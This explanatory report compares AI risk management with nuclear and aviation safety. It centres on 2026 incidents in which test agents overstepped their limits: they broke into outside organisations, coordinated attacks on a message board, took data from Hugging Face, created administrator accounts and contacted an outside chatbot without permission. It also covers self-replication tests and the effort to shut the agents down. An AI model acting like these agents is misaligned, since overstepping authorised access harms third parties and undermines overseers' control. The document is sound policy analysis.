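On 30 July Anthropic disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some as far back as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that one model had published a malicious package in a public code library, and that the package ran on 15 systems. All 15 ran the same file, much as the computers in the CrowdStrike crash did, so the number is little evidence of whether one infected system would infect another.

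The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, found 19 unsanctioned actions in a series of its own security tests. They occurred in 10 of 122 runs, a rough rate of one run in twelve. If the 19 actions had been spread among the runs at random, about 18 runs would have had at least one, so an agent that oversteps once seems likely to do it again. The numbers are small, though, and the tests asked agents to attack computers, which makes overstepping easier than it would be for an agent that books appointments.

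### Did anything spread faster than people could respond?

The number of agents posting on the message board grew quickly at first, then more slowly. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, and after six hours, 76 had. Starting from one agent, the number doubled about every half hour for the first three hours. At the average rate of the next three hours, it would have taken nearly six hours to double. On 11 July, after an agent first got data out of Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% in less than a day.

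This spread was only partly contagion and partly the result of a common cause, though it looks like an R well above 1. Every recruit was an agent that OpenAI itself had launched, including new batches on 10 and 11 July. Many also found the board on their own, because they had similar tasks and were searching in the same place. The supply of recruits ended when OpenAI stopped launching agents.

As far as the published accounts show, the computers the agents broke into carried out their commands, but the models stayed on OpenAI's machines. A breached computer could therefore be useful to the agents without becoming an attacker itself, and none would have carried on the attack after OpenAI shut down the agents. In that sense, which is the most important one, the R for computers was close to zero.

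Schneier compares the case with the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that escaped and disrupted thousands of computers, to ask why nobody has prosecuted OpenAI. The comparison is a good one for that question, but the two cases are technically quite different, because each computer the worm infected went on to infect others.

Worms also show that a failure that stays inside computers can spread out of control, even without AI. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of computers infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the computers it could infect, too quickly for anyone to respond in time.

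The Hugging Face attack was slow by comparison. The agents first succeeded in getting data out at 04:38 on 11 July, and first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines almost eleven and a half hours later, at 16:07. If OpenAI had received an alert at 04:38 and taken as long to react as it did on 19 July, its staff would have begun stopping the test at about 10:12, nearly six hours before those commands ran. Much like the operators in Ohio in 2003, they had time to act but didn't know that they needed to. The attack also happened on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

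The agents kept running for five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the start of the shutdown, long enough to read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's systems and create a new administrator account. Three minutes before staff began stopping the runs, one agent solved its assigned problem. Unlike Slammer or the trading programs, the attack did not move too fast for people to respond, but later models may complete the same steps in less than eleven hours.

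### Whether a model can copy itself

An agent would be much harder to stop if it could install itself on other computers, as a worm does. AISI's RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, measure the skills this would take: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights, getting the copy to run on a new machine, and keeping it running there. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model at the time had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

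In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI put the success rate of leading models on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% two years earlier. AISI cautioned that the tests are simplified and that models were unlikely to manage the whole process in real-world conditions. However, the results are older than the models that attacked Hugging Face, so they may understate what the latest models can do.

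An agent that usually succeeds at each step of copying itself can still usually fail to complete the whole sequence. Suppose that copying takes four steps and that an agent completes each one 60% of the time. It then completes all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). If it gets eight attempts before somebody shuts it down, it makes just over one new copy on average, so R is slightly above 1. If better defences cut the success rate for each step to 20%, the agent would need 625 attempts to average one new copy. Quick detection also lowers R, because it reduces the number of attempts.

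A large model would also be harder to spread than a worm. Slammer fitted into a single small message and ran on ordinary computers, but the weights of a leading model are enormous and need expensive chips, which their owners usually monitor and pay for by the hour. Smaller models would be easier to run on other computers but less able to break into them.

Amodei's forecast of a botnet that takes over the internet doesn't necessarily depend on models copying themselves. A swarm could stay in one data centre and send orders to millions of hijacked computers, as the agents did on a small scale in July. That would be very damaging, but the swarm could be switched off at that data centre. No single shutdown would be enough if copies of the model were running on stolen computing power in many countries.

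### What switching off involves

OpenAI owned the models and controlled the computers they ran on, and no customer depended on the prototype. Even with these advantages, it had no single control like the one that shuts down a reactor. Staff began stopping the test on 19 July and had blocked it completely by the next day. They also had to remove what the agents had left behind, including 22 administrator accounts and 311 stores of data that had served as message boards. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that every use of that family of models was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training of the prototype and the models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version it had found still running.

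The shutdown took ten days from the first alert, and most of that time was spent finding what had to be stopped. OpenAI is now building a tool that can find and halt tests anywhere in the company, and a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. The automatic system resembles the exchange's five-second halt, since neither requires a person to understand the problem first.

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, the main model in the attack, which also limited research. Wijk and colleagues could read what the agents had done, but they couldn't question the prototype or rerun it under different conditions to see what had affected its behavior.

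OpenAI then made two wider pauses. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Models already in use could keep running. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so the pause can't have delayed it by much.

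On 20 September, a little over three weeks after the large run restarted, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission. OpenAI stopped the run. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. This much broader measure was also more awkward, because a company can't learn whether its models have become safer if it stops testing them, and it loses their help in looking for its own security holes if it stops using them with tools.

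OpenAI hasn't published what either pause cost, but the price of chips gives some idea of the scale. If a company has $10 billion worth of chips that are useful for five years, leaving them all idle for two weeks would waste about $77 million. In practice, the company could use many of them for other work, and it would probably worry more about falling behind its competitors. A week after the second pause began, news came that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, so the decision wasn't simply a result of the pause.

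These pauses show that a company can stop its most advanced work when it wants to and bear the consequences. They are weaker evidence that it can restart safely, because an agent was outside its limits again three weeks after the August restart. In September the company gave no date for resuming, but said it would do so when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

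## How AI differs from nuclear plants and aircraft

OpenAI needed ten days to find and shut down everything connected with the July attack. The operators of a nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction in seconds by dropping neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. But the core keeps producing enough heat to melt itself, whereas a model does nothing once its computers stop. A comparison between AI and nuclear plants or aircraft can therefore be right about one property and badly wrong about another.

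| | Nuclear plant | Airliner | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous energy on site | A core holding years of fuel | Tonnes of fuel, plus speed and height | Almost none in the model; otherwise depends on what it controls |
| What remains after shutdown | Decay heat and radioactive material | Little on the ground, but it can't stop in the air | Copies of the weights, and the results of past actions |
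| Identical copies | From one to a few dozen of a design | Hundreds or thousands of a type | Possibly millions running at once |
| Speed of design change | Years | Years for a new type, months for many changes | Weeks or months, or minutes for a prompt |
| Written specification | Detailed | Detailed | Mostly limited to the software around the model |
| Failure data | Decades of records on parts, but few severe accidents | Decades of records from millions of flights a year | Test scores and incident reports, but few rates of harm in use |
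| Behaviour under attack | An attacker has to reach the equipment, its computers or the staff | An attacker has to reach the equipment, its computers or the crew | An attacker can steer it with ordinary text and repeat the attack on other copies |
| Ability to pursue a goal | None | None beyond holding a set course | An agent can look for another way when something blocks it |

A runaway reactor is driven by the energy in its core, whereas a runaway AI failure would depend on computing power and access to other machines. The energy on site therefore matters less for AI than whether an agent can seek out more of these resources. What remains after shutdown also matters, because it determines whether stopping the first machine is enough.

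The number of copies and the speed of change matter mainly for cascading failure. A flaw in a widely used model is a common cause, not a cascade, but it can start a separate cascade on the same day in every organisation that depends on the model. An update can spread such a flaw quickly, as CrowdStrike's did. An attacker can cause either kind of failure, by disabling something that many others depend on or by releasing something that spreads by itself.

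Although a lack of specifications or failure data doesn't make a flaw spread faster, people need both to predict failures. The nuclear and aviation industries rely on such predictions for much of their safety.

### How reactors limit an accident

Most reactors slow down as they heat up, which engineers call negative feedback. In the usual design, the water that cools the core also slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium. If the power rises, the water gets hotter and less dense, so it slows fewer neutrons and fewer atoms split. Hotter fuel also absorbs more neutrons without splitting. Both effects push the reproduction number back towards 1. The Chernobyl reactor did the opposite at low power. Graphite slowed its neutrons and the water mostly absorbed them, so when water boiled away the power rose, which boiled away more water.

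In most water-cooled nuclear reactors, water becomes less dense as it heats up, which slows the reaction. No law of physics slows an AI agent in this way. Some computer failures do limit themselves, as the Slammer worm did when it clogged the connections it needed to spread. Others make themselves worse, as the failed renewals did in the Amazon outage. Engineers have to build limits for an agent themselves, such as a cap on how many actions it may take in an hour. Unlike the physical effect in a reactor, that cap can be removed later to make the product faster.

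After a reactor's chain reaction stops, the fragments of split atoms keep decaying and giving off heat. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is about 6 to 7% of the reactor's full power, so a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces around 200. A day later it produces about half a percent, or 15 megawatts, which is still enough to boil away some 24 tonnes of water an hour. In March 2011, the three reactors then running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan successfully shut down automatically after an earthquake. The tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators, the cooling failed, and decay heat melted all three cores over the next few days.

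A reactor core keeps producing decay heat after shutdown, and an engineer can calculate how much for any given hour. The closest equivalent in AI is the lasting effects of what a model has already done, such as the administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents left behind. These effects don't fade on a known schedule, and OpenAI had to search for the accounts.

The last physical barrier around a reactor is the containment, typically a steel-lined building with concrete walls about a metre thick. It is a large part of why so little radioactive material escaped at Three Mile Island, and Chernobyl had no full equivalent. AI developers also use the word "containment" for the closed test environments in which they run agents. But engineers can calculate the maximum pressure that steam will put on a wall, whereas an agent may keep trying different ways out until one works. Steam also behaves the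 same way from year to year, while a stronger model may get out of an environment that held its predecessor.

Containment is one layer of what the nuclear industry calls defence in depth. The fuel is a ceramic that traps most of the radioactive material, metal tubes enclose the fuel, a thick steel vessel encloses the tubes, and the containment encloses the vessel. Further layers are emergency equipment, operating procedures and, as a last resort, evacuation. Like any backups, the layers need to fail independently, but at Fukushima one flood disabled most of the emergency equipment.

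An AI company can also build layers of protection, for instance by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs, monitoring its outputs and restricting which machines it can reach. These layers also need to be independent, so a monitor that is a copy of the model it watches adds little. Attackers add to the problem because they can test the layers one at a time and keep whatever works.

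### Estimating how often a core will melt

Nuclear regulators use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the frequency of accidents from the failure rates of parts and the ways those failures combine, because they can't wait for meltdowns to happen and count them. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the first full assessment of this kind in 1975.

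The analysts start with an initial fault and follow what could happen next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its outside electricity once in twenty years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in a hundred, and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause. By the beta-factor calculation in the section on shared clouds, both fail together about 1.08 times in a thousand. Suppose also that staff fail to restore power before the core overheats one time in ten. The frequency of core damage by this route is then

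0.05 × 0.00108 × 0.1 = 0.0000054 per year

or about once in 185,000 years. The analysts repeat the calculation for every other route they can think of and add up the results. They can then work out which repair would reduce the total most, which is often more useful than the total itself.

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Eva Behrens and Bengüsu Özcan of the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, compares nuclear safety targets across countries. For the United States, it gives a limit of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years and one large release of radioactive material per million reactor-years. This means that the containment and other late defences should prevent a large release in 99 out of 100 core-damage accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted these figures as goals and uses them to judge designs and changes, although the paper calls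 them requirements. France's limit for core damage is ten times stricter than the American one. Britain relies less on numbers and requires operators to reduce each risk until further reductions would cost far more than they were worth.

The record is somewhat worse than the American goal. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had major core melts, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima as one event is fairer, because one wave caused all three melts, but the rate is then about one in 6,700, still worse than the goal. Many of those reactors were older designs outside the United States, so the comparison doesn't prove that American plants miss their goal, but it does suggest caution about the calculations, which can only include the routes to a core melt that somebody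 thought of and took seriously.

Analysts could apply the method to an AI data centre with few changes, since much of the equipment is the same, including the backup generators. They could also apply it to a model with one narrow job if they had measured how often it made each kind of mistake. Applying it to an agent is much harder. Before May 2026, for example, an analyst would have had to foresee the route by which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face and estimate how likely each step was. The method is also hard to apply to deliberate attacks, because the number of attacks on a model depends on what attackers expect to gain, whereas a generator fails at much the same rate whether or not anyone gains from it.

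### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation's best-known target is that each type of catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this limit comes from a target for the whole aircraft, whose systems together should cause less than one accident in ten million hours. A large aircraft has perhaps a hundred separate failure conditions that could kill people, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

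Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, explains the European rule as meaning that nobody expects such a failure during the entire working life of all aeroplanes of one type. If a thousand aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, they fly 90 million hours in total, and a condition exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring in that time. If all hundred conditions were at the limit, there would be about nine accidents.

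The number is not the only rule. Engineers must also assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance for aircraft manufacturers from the Federal Aviation Administration, required the aircraft to be able to continue and land safely after such a failure. Its replacement, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Under that definition, a flaw common to every copy of a model would count as a single failure, and adding more copies wouldn't satisfy the rule. (MCAS, the program in the 737 MAX accidents, got past these rules because Boeing had classed its failure as less than catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would correct it.)

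The current guidance excludes two things that matter for AI. Its definition of outside events leaves out sabotage, so the probabilities cover accidents but not attacks. It also separates failures, such as a broken sensor, from errors, such as a mistake in a program's design. Failures have rates, but errors don't count as failures even though they can cause them, so the probabilities don't include the chance that a programmer made a mistake.

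Aviation addresses software errors through a standard called DO-178C, which sets out how developers must write and check programs. It sorts software into five levels by the worst harm its failure could cause, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect on safety. At level A, the developer must meet 71 objectives. An inspector must be able to trace every requirement to particular lines of code and to tests, and trace those back to the requirement. The tests must also exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program lowers the nose only when the speed is low and the flaps are up, a tester must show that changing either condition alone changes what the program does.

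DO-178C provides good reasons for confidence in a program without producing a failure rate. A trained model runs on ordinary code, and a developer could make that code meet all 71 objectives. The program would then multiply the weights correctly, but the hospital still wouldn't know whether the model will read 03/04 as 3 April.

### Grounding a fleet and investigating a crash

Aviation regulators can respond to a common-cause failure by grounding every aircraft of one type with a single order, as they did with the 737 MAX within days of its second crash. This works because each airliner is registered, needs a valid certificate to fly and has to land at an airport, where somebody will notice it. The order also grounds aircraft that have shown no sign of trouble, which is sensible if they share the flaw.

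A hosted model is even easier to ground than an aircraft. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its users on the evening the government's order arrived. But an open-weight model isn't on any register, so nobody can ground it. Grounding also becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on a model. An airline can lease other aircraft, but in 2026 a handful of companies supplied most of the leading models and had limited spare capacity.

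After a crash, investigators who don't regulate the industry try to find the cause. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does this. It can demand evidence and often criticises the regulator, the FAA. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, so people have less reason to hide what they know. Each aircraft carries recorders that can survive a crash. An investigation commonly takes a year or more.

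The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack had far more records than a crash investigator usually gets, but they lacked time, legal power and a working copy of the main model to test. A government could fairly easily provide all three, and none requires a specification or a failure rate, so accident investigation may be the aviation practice that AI could adopt soonest.

### Why testing can't establish such a low rate

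If nobody can follow a model's reasoning line by line, an obvious alternative is to run it for a long time and count the failures. Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, testers need a run so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

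e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

A single unit would have to run for about 342,000 years without a failure to show that it meets the target. If it failed once, it would need about 4.7 billion hours, or roughly 540,000 years. Even showing that reactors meet the much looser American goal would take 30,000 reactor-years without a core melt, which is more than all the world's reactors have run in total.

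Decades before chatbots, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can show that software is reliable enough for people's lives to depend on it. Adding a second, separately written program doesn't avoid the problem. If each program failed once in 30,000 hours, independently of the other, both would fail together about once in a billion hours. But showing that they were independent at such low rates would take as much testing as before. According to a related NASA page, developers of such software have to use formal methods, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Most of what a large model does has no specification, so formal methods can't verify it.

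AI developers seem able to avoid the long wait to accumulate operating hours, because they can run many copies of a system at once. A million copies would together complete 3 billion hours in about 125 days, far faster than any aircraft manufacturer could.

The calculation wrongly treats a million copies as a million separate trials. Suppose the hospital's model misreads dates only on 29 February. A 125-day test that began in March 2027 would not reveal this flaw, despite covering 3 billion hours of operation, and every copy would go wrong at once on 29 February 2028. For a flaw of this kind, 125 days of testing provide only 125 days of evidence, however many copies take part. By the same formula, a test with no failures would show with 95% confidence only that all the copies fail together less often than about once every 42 days.

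The average failure rate also doesn't show how much damage a shared flaw does. If a million copies each fail independently at 10⁻⁹ per hour, one fails about every six weeks and the rest carry on. If they only ever fail together, at the same average rate, all million fail in the same hour about once every 114,000 years on average. Society could easily cope with the first pattern, but perhaps not with the second.

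Frequent updates also make the figure less reliable. If a developer replaces its model every three months, the version under test will be gone before the 125 days are up. The hours spent on the old version provide some evidence about the new one, but less than they would with an ordinary program, because fine-tuning can affect unrelated tasks. The method also assumes that somebody notices each failure, which is reasonable for a crash but not for a wrong appointment.

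Measuring reliability is still useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though not in every case, and that they miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Easier targets also require much less testing. Showing that a model fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours of testing, which a thousand copies could complete in about 30 hours. Because the copies could share flaws, testers would also need to cover many different conditions.

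A separate safety device could then provide the rest of the risk reduction. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Khlaaf and Myers West, reproduces the four-level scale that engineers use for such devices. A device at the lowest level cuts the risk by a factor of between 10 and 100, and one at the highest level by between 10,000 and 100,000. The insulin pump switch that missed one overdose in a hundred would be on the border between the two lowest levels. If a model goes wrong once in 10,000 hours, adding an independent device at the very top of the scale would reduce dangerous failures to one in a billion hours. The remaining difficulty is making the device simple enough to test and the equipment safe when it stops.

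### LeCun's turbojets

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his part in developing modern AI, thinks the current lack of a method for making AI safe proves very little. He was chief AI scientist at Meta when he made the argument and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs. Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?* quotes him comparing this to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered because turbojets did not exist yet, and human-level AI did not exist when LeCun spoke. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable, and he expects the same of AI.

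In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun says that nobody would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people in it without testing it. He says it is easy to imagine hundreds of ways a turbojet can blow up, but designing one that doesn't takes real expertise. He also describes a design in which engineers build fixed objectives into an AI system so that it can't produce an output that violates them.

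He is right that a solution may still be found even if no one can describe it in advance. But TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error behind today's aviation safety. For example, two British Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months in 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked, and their findings made later aircraft safer.

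LeCun and Andreessen have both listed inventions that people once feared but that turned out well, such as fire, the printing press and trains. Their critics call this survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from a sample that leaves out the failures. The list omits passenger airships and some pesticides, whose critics were right. To add AI to the list, someone would first have to know that it is safe, which is the point in dispute.

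This reply shows that the list proves nothing, but not that AI is dangerous. It also applies better to the list than to the turbojet, which LeCun uses mainly to explain how engineering works. He could even cite the airships in his favour, since people gave them up after a few disasters and civilisation carried on.

The turbojet argument works only if each error is small enough to survive and obvious enough to learn from. A Comet crash could kill everyone on board, but it couldn't bring down the other Comets, and it was impossible to miss. Most AI errors are also small, though some are hard to notice. The runaway swarm that Amodei fears would not be small. LeCun also assumes that testing comes before the danger. An engine can fail on a test stand without damaging anything beyond it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage during a test.

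### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, think AI companies have borrowed the language of nuclear safety without its standards. Their April 2025 paper, which is mainly about military uses, begins with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should kill no more than one in 10,000 of the people exposed to it each year, roughly the risk of everyday life, and that designers should aim for one in 100 million. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risks, but the public and its representatives should decide which ones to accept.

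Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both. Their example is the "safety case", which in the nuclear industry is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, measured against a limit that someone else has set. AI companies use the term for arguments about models in general. They also use it for claims such as that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe", without saying what would count as a catastrophe or what likelihood would be too high. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which is much more sympathetic to the idea, also found little clarity about what a safety case for the most advanced models would look like.

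Their complaint about missing numbers is strong. They are less convincing when they dismiss worries about a model's own behaviour as speculative, because fifteen months later OpenAI's agents did much of what those worries described. They also insist that safety depends on a defined use, but the prototype had no use yet, so their approach leaves the same gap as Arkoudas's.

They reject average human performance as the standard for AI, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The robotaxi jams support this argument, since human drivers don't all stop at once and wait for instructions.

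The history is slightly more favorable to AI companies than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. The first large American nuclear power plant opened in 1957, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not adopt its safety goals until 1986, seven years after Three Mile Island. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States likewise introduced safety guidelines for its federal dams only after several had failed in the 1970s. Contrary to LeCun, they conclude that AI regulators can copy the rules other industries learned from accidents without waiting for similar accidents in AI.

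Behrens and Özcan compare AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In those four industries, a government agency decides how much risk is acceptable, and the company has to prove that its product stays within the limit. In AI, they found that each company chose its own limits and tests. As of October 2024, these differed between companies. If a model could help a student with basic scientific training make a dangerous pathogen, Anthropic's policy was to stop developing it, while OpenAI's was to withhold it but possibly continue development. Both companies have since rewritten their policies, which supports the finding that AI companies set their own limits.

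Of the four industries, medicine may be the best match for a trained model. Regulators approve drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, based on trials, and they weigh the benefits against the harm instead of demanding no more than one failure in a billion. They also keep monitoring drugs after approval, because trials can miss rare side effects. If 3,000 patients take a drug without a certain side effect, the formula used for flight hours shows only that fewer than about one patient in a thousand will get it. Unlike a drug, however, an AI system can change after approval and may look for ways around the controls on it.

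AI companies avoid frequencies for a practical reason. They can test whether a model can break into a computer, but how often someone will use it to do so depends on criminals, defences and luck. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold describes something a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards, such as carrying out a certain cyberattack. A risk threshold limits the probability of a given amount of harm. For example, a model must not raise the chance of a costly cyberattack by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply, so they recommend using them to choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for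 frontier AI*, people from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed such limits with AI developers at the AI Action Summit, but the terms still had no agreed definition.

In October 2024, Behrens and Özcan found no company framework with a quantitative limit based on likelihood and severity, and Khlaaf and Myers West made the same criticism six months later. Some developers publish accident rates for a narrow use. Waymo reports crashes per million miles, which is possible because a car has a defined job, a crash is easy to recognise and miles are easy to count. For general-purpose agents, the closest equivalents are test results such as the AI Security Institute's count of unsanctioned actions. Estimating an accident frequency from these results would require knowing how many such tasks agents perform in a year, how closely the tests resemble them, and how often unsanctioned actions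 cause harm.

### Liability borrowed from both industries

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes borrowing from both industries. Certified AI companies would have a limit on what they must pay after a disaster, as in nuclear power. They would also keep the kind of documentation that DO-178C requires in aviation. The paper argues that careful records would make safety claims easier to check and reduce responsible developers' exposure to lawsuits.

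The nuclear industry's model for liability is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of each American plant buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to a fixed amount per reactor. This brings the total to roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond that. Because every operator might have to pay for another's accident, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute that inspects all their plants.

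A similar pool might make AI companies watch one another more closely. But if an AI failure caused $200 billion in damage, well within the range that Amodei has suggested, a $16 billion pool would leave 92% of it to the victims or the taxpayer. Insurers would also have trouble setting the premium, because they don't know how often such failures happen. An annual chance of one in 1,000 of that much damage implies a basic premium of $200 million, while a chance of one in 100,000 implies $2 million. The pool would also miss people who run open-weight models at home, whereas the government knows who runs every reactor.

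An aircraft's certificate covers a design that may stay in service for decades, but a model's certificate might need renewing every few months, or whenever someone changed the prompt. Aviation's documentation practices are easier to apply to AI, because a company can keep good records without knowing any failure rates. It could record which data it used, which tests each version passed, which faults it knew about and who approved the release. Investigators would have found such records useful in July. But aviation records link each requirement to the code that carries it out, and for a trained model they could link it only to a file of weights.

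## What critical infrastructure status would change in law

Critical infrastructure status wouldn't by itself require an AI company to keep the records that investigators needed in July. In the United States, the status mainly identifies industries for federal agencies to help and consult, and most binding duties come from other laws. Britain and the European Union are attaching more duties to the status, but neither gives it to AI as a whole.

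### How an industry joins the American list

Congress defined critical infrastructure in 2001 without naming any industries, so presidents have named them since. President Biden's memorandum of April 2024 kept sixteen sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government services and facilities, health care, information technology, nuclear power, transport, and water. President Trump could add AI by signing another memorandum. He had not announced such a decision by the end of November 2026.

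Congress asked CISA, in a defence law for 2021, to draw up its four tests for a new sector. The tests guide the decision but don't bind the President. CISA had suggested assessing two candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biology), and Biden's memorandum left both out. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, officials said that space was already so much a part of "many different sectors" that separate status made no sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy weren't unusual enough.

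The group argues that AI passes the test these two failed. It says that no agency has broad enough authority over AI's risks, and that threats such as poisoned training data and stolen weights have no parallel in other sectors. The second point is fair for models. But the reason officials gave for leaving out space seems to apply even more strongly to AI, since much of the group's case is that AI is spreading through government, finance and energy.

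### The four tests applied to data centres, models and chips

Data centres, models and chips get different results under CISA's tests: a common function, a debilitating loss, a gap in existing rules and a benefit from coordination.

Data centres share an obvious function, which is to run computers for other people. Losing one building would rarely be debilitating for a country, and even the Amazon outage of October 2025 was over within a day. Losing a large part of northern Virginia's data centres for several weeks probably would be debilitating. Federal regulators have begun to narrow the gap in existing rules by ordering reliability standards on the electrical side, but no single agency oversees the buildings' security. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) also argues that too many overlapping rules slow construction and favour the largest companies, which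 leaves the country with single points of failure. Both complaints can be true, since a site may need a dozen permits and still have no federal standard for its fences. Coordination would clearly help, if only because grid operators need to know how each site's backup system behaves.

The proposed status would be difficult to apply because it covers only AI data centres. Many buildings run AI alongside websites and company accounts, and in May 2026 grid planners were only beginning to collect figures on how much of each building's use was for AI. Since a fire or a drone does the same damage whatever the servers are computing, the status could cover all large data centres, which would be easier to apply.

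Models have a less definite function, although electricity has many uses too. They do worst on the second test. Fable 5 was unavailable for nineteen days in June, and few people suffered much because other models could do most of its work. Losing all the leading models at once would be far more serious, especially for organisations that no longer have staff who can do the work. The test also concerns disruption, and a model that stays online but misreads dates hasn't been disrupted. On the third test, models have the best case of the three, because no federal agency has general authority over them. Coordination would help too, since a company that discovers a new way of stealing weights may have no reason to tell its competitors.

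Chips have a clear function, but a shortage would do harm only gradually. If a chip lasts five years and a company replaces a fifth of its stock each year, a six-month halt in deliveries would reduce its computing power by about a tenth and prevent any expansion it had planned for that period. The American government already intervenes heavily through subsidies and export controls. Many of the most important factories are in Taiwan, where designating chips as critical infrastructure under American law would give no agency any authority.

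On these tests, the case is strongest for data centres. The case for models depends on how much the country comes to rely on them, and it will strengthen if customers get rid of their alternatives.

### What the August proposal would bring

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the President to cover all three in one memorandum, along with the platforms that deliver models to customers. The memorandum would first assign a lead agency, officially called a Sector Risk Management Agency. Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the proposal with Terrence Kelly, told CyberScoop that CISA was the best choice because it already leads eight sectors and is used to problems that spread between industries.

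The lead agency would bring AI companies together with other sectors and identify the few whose failure would do the most damage, so that they got help first. Intelligence agencies would study threats to AI and share what they legally could with the industry. The lead agency could also coordinate financing, faster permits and the use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct companies to fill its orders first. CyberScoop adds that companies in a recognised sector can get security software, threat intelligence and help after an attack, often for free.

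These are mostly benefits rather than obligations. The proposal would have the lead agency write standards for security and resilience, but it also asks Congress to give the executive power to set minimum requirements, which suggests that the memorandum wouldn't be enough. A sector can have critical status without binding security rules. The chemical industry's federal security rules for high-risk sites expired in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew them, but chemicals stayed on the list of critical sectors. Even with binding rules, the emphasis would be on protecting AI from attackers. A memorandum of this kind wouldn't set a maximum error rate for a model or require approval before its release.

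### The duty to report incidents

The most definite obligation comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Under its draft rules, companies in the sixteen sectors must report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* gave autumn 2026 as the expected date for the final rules.

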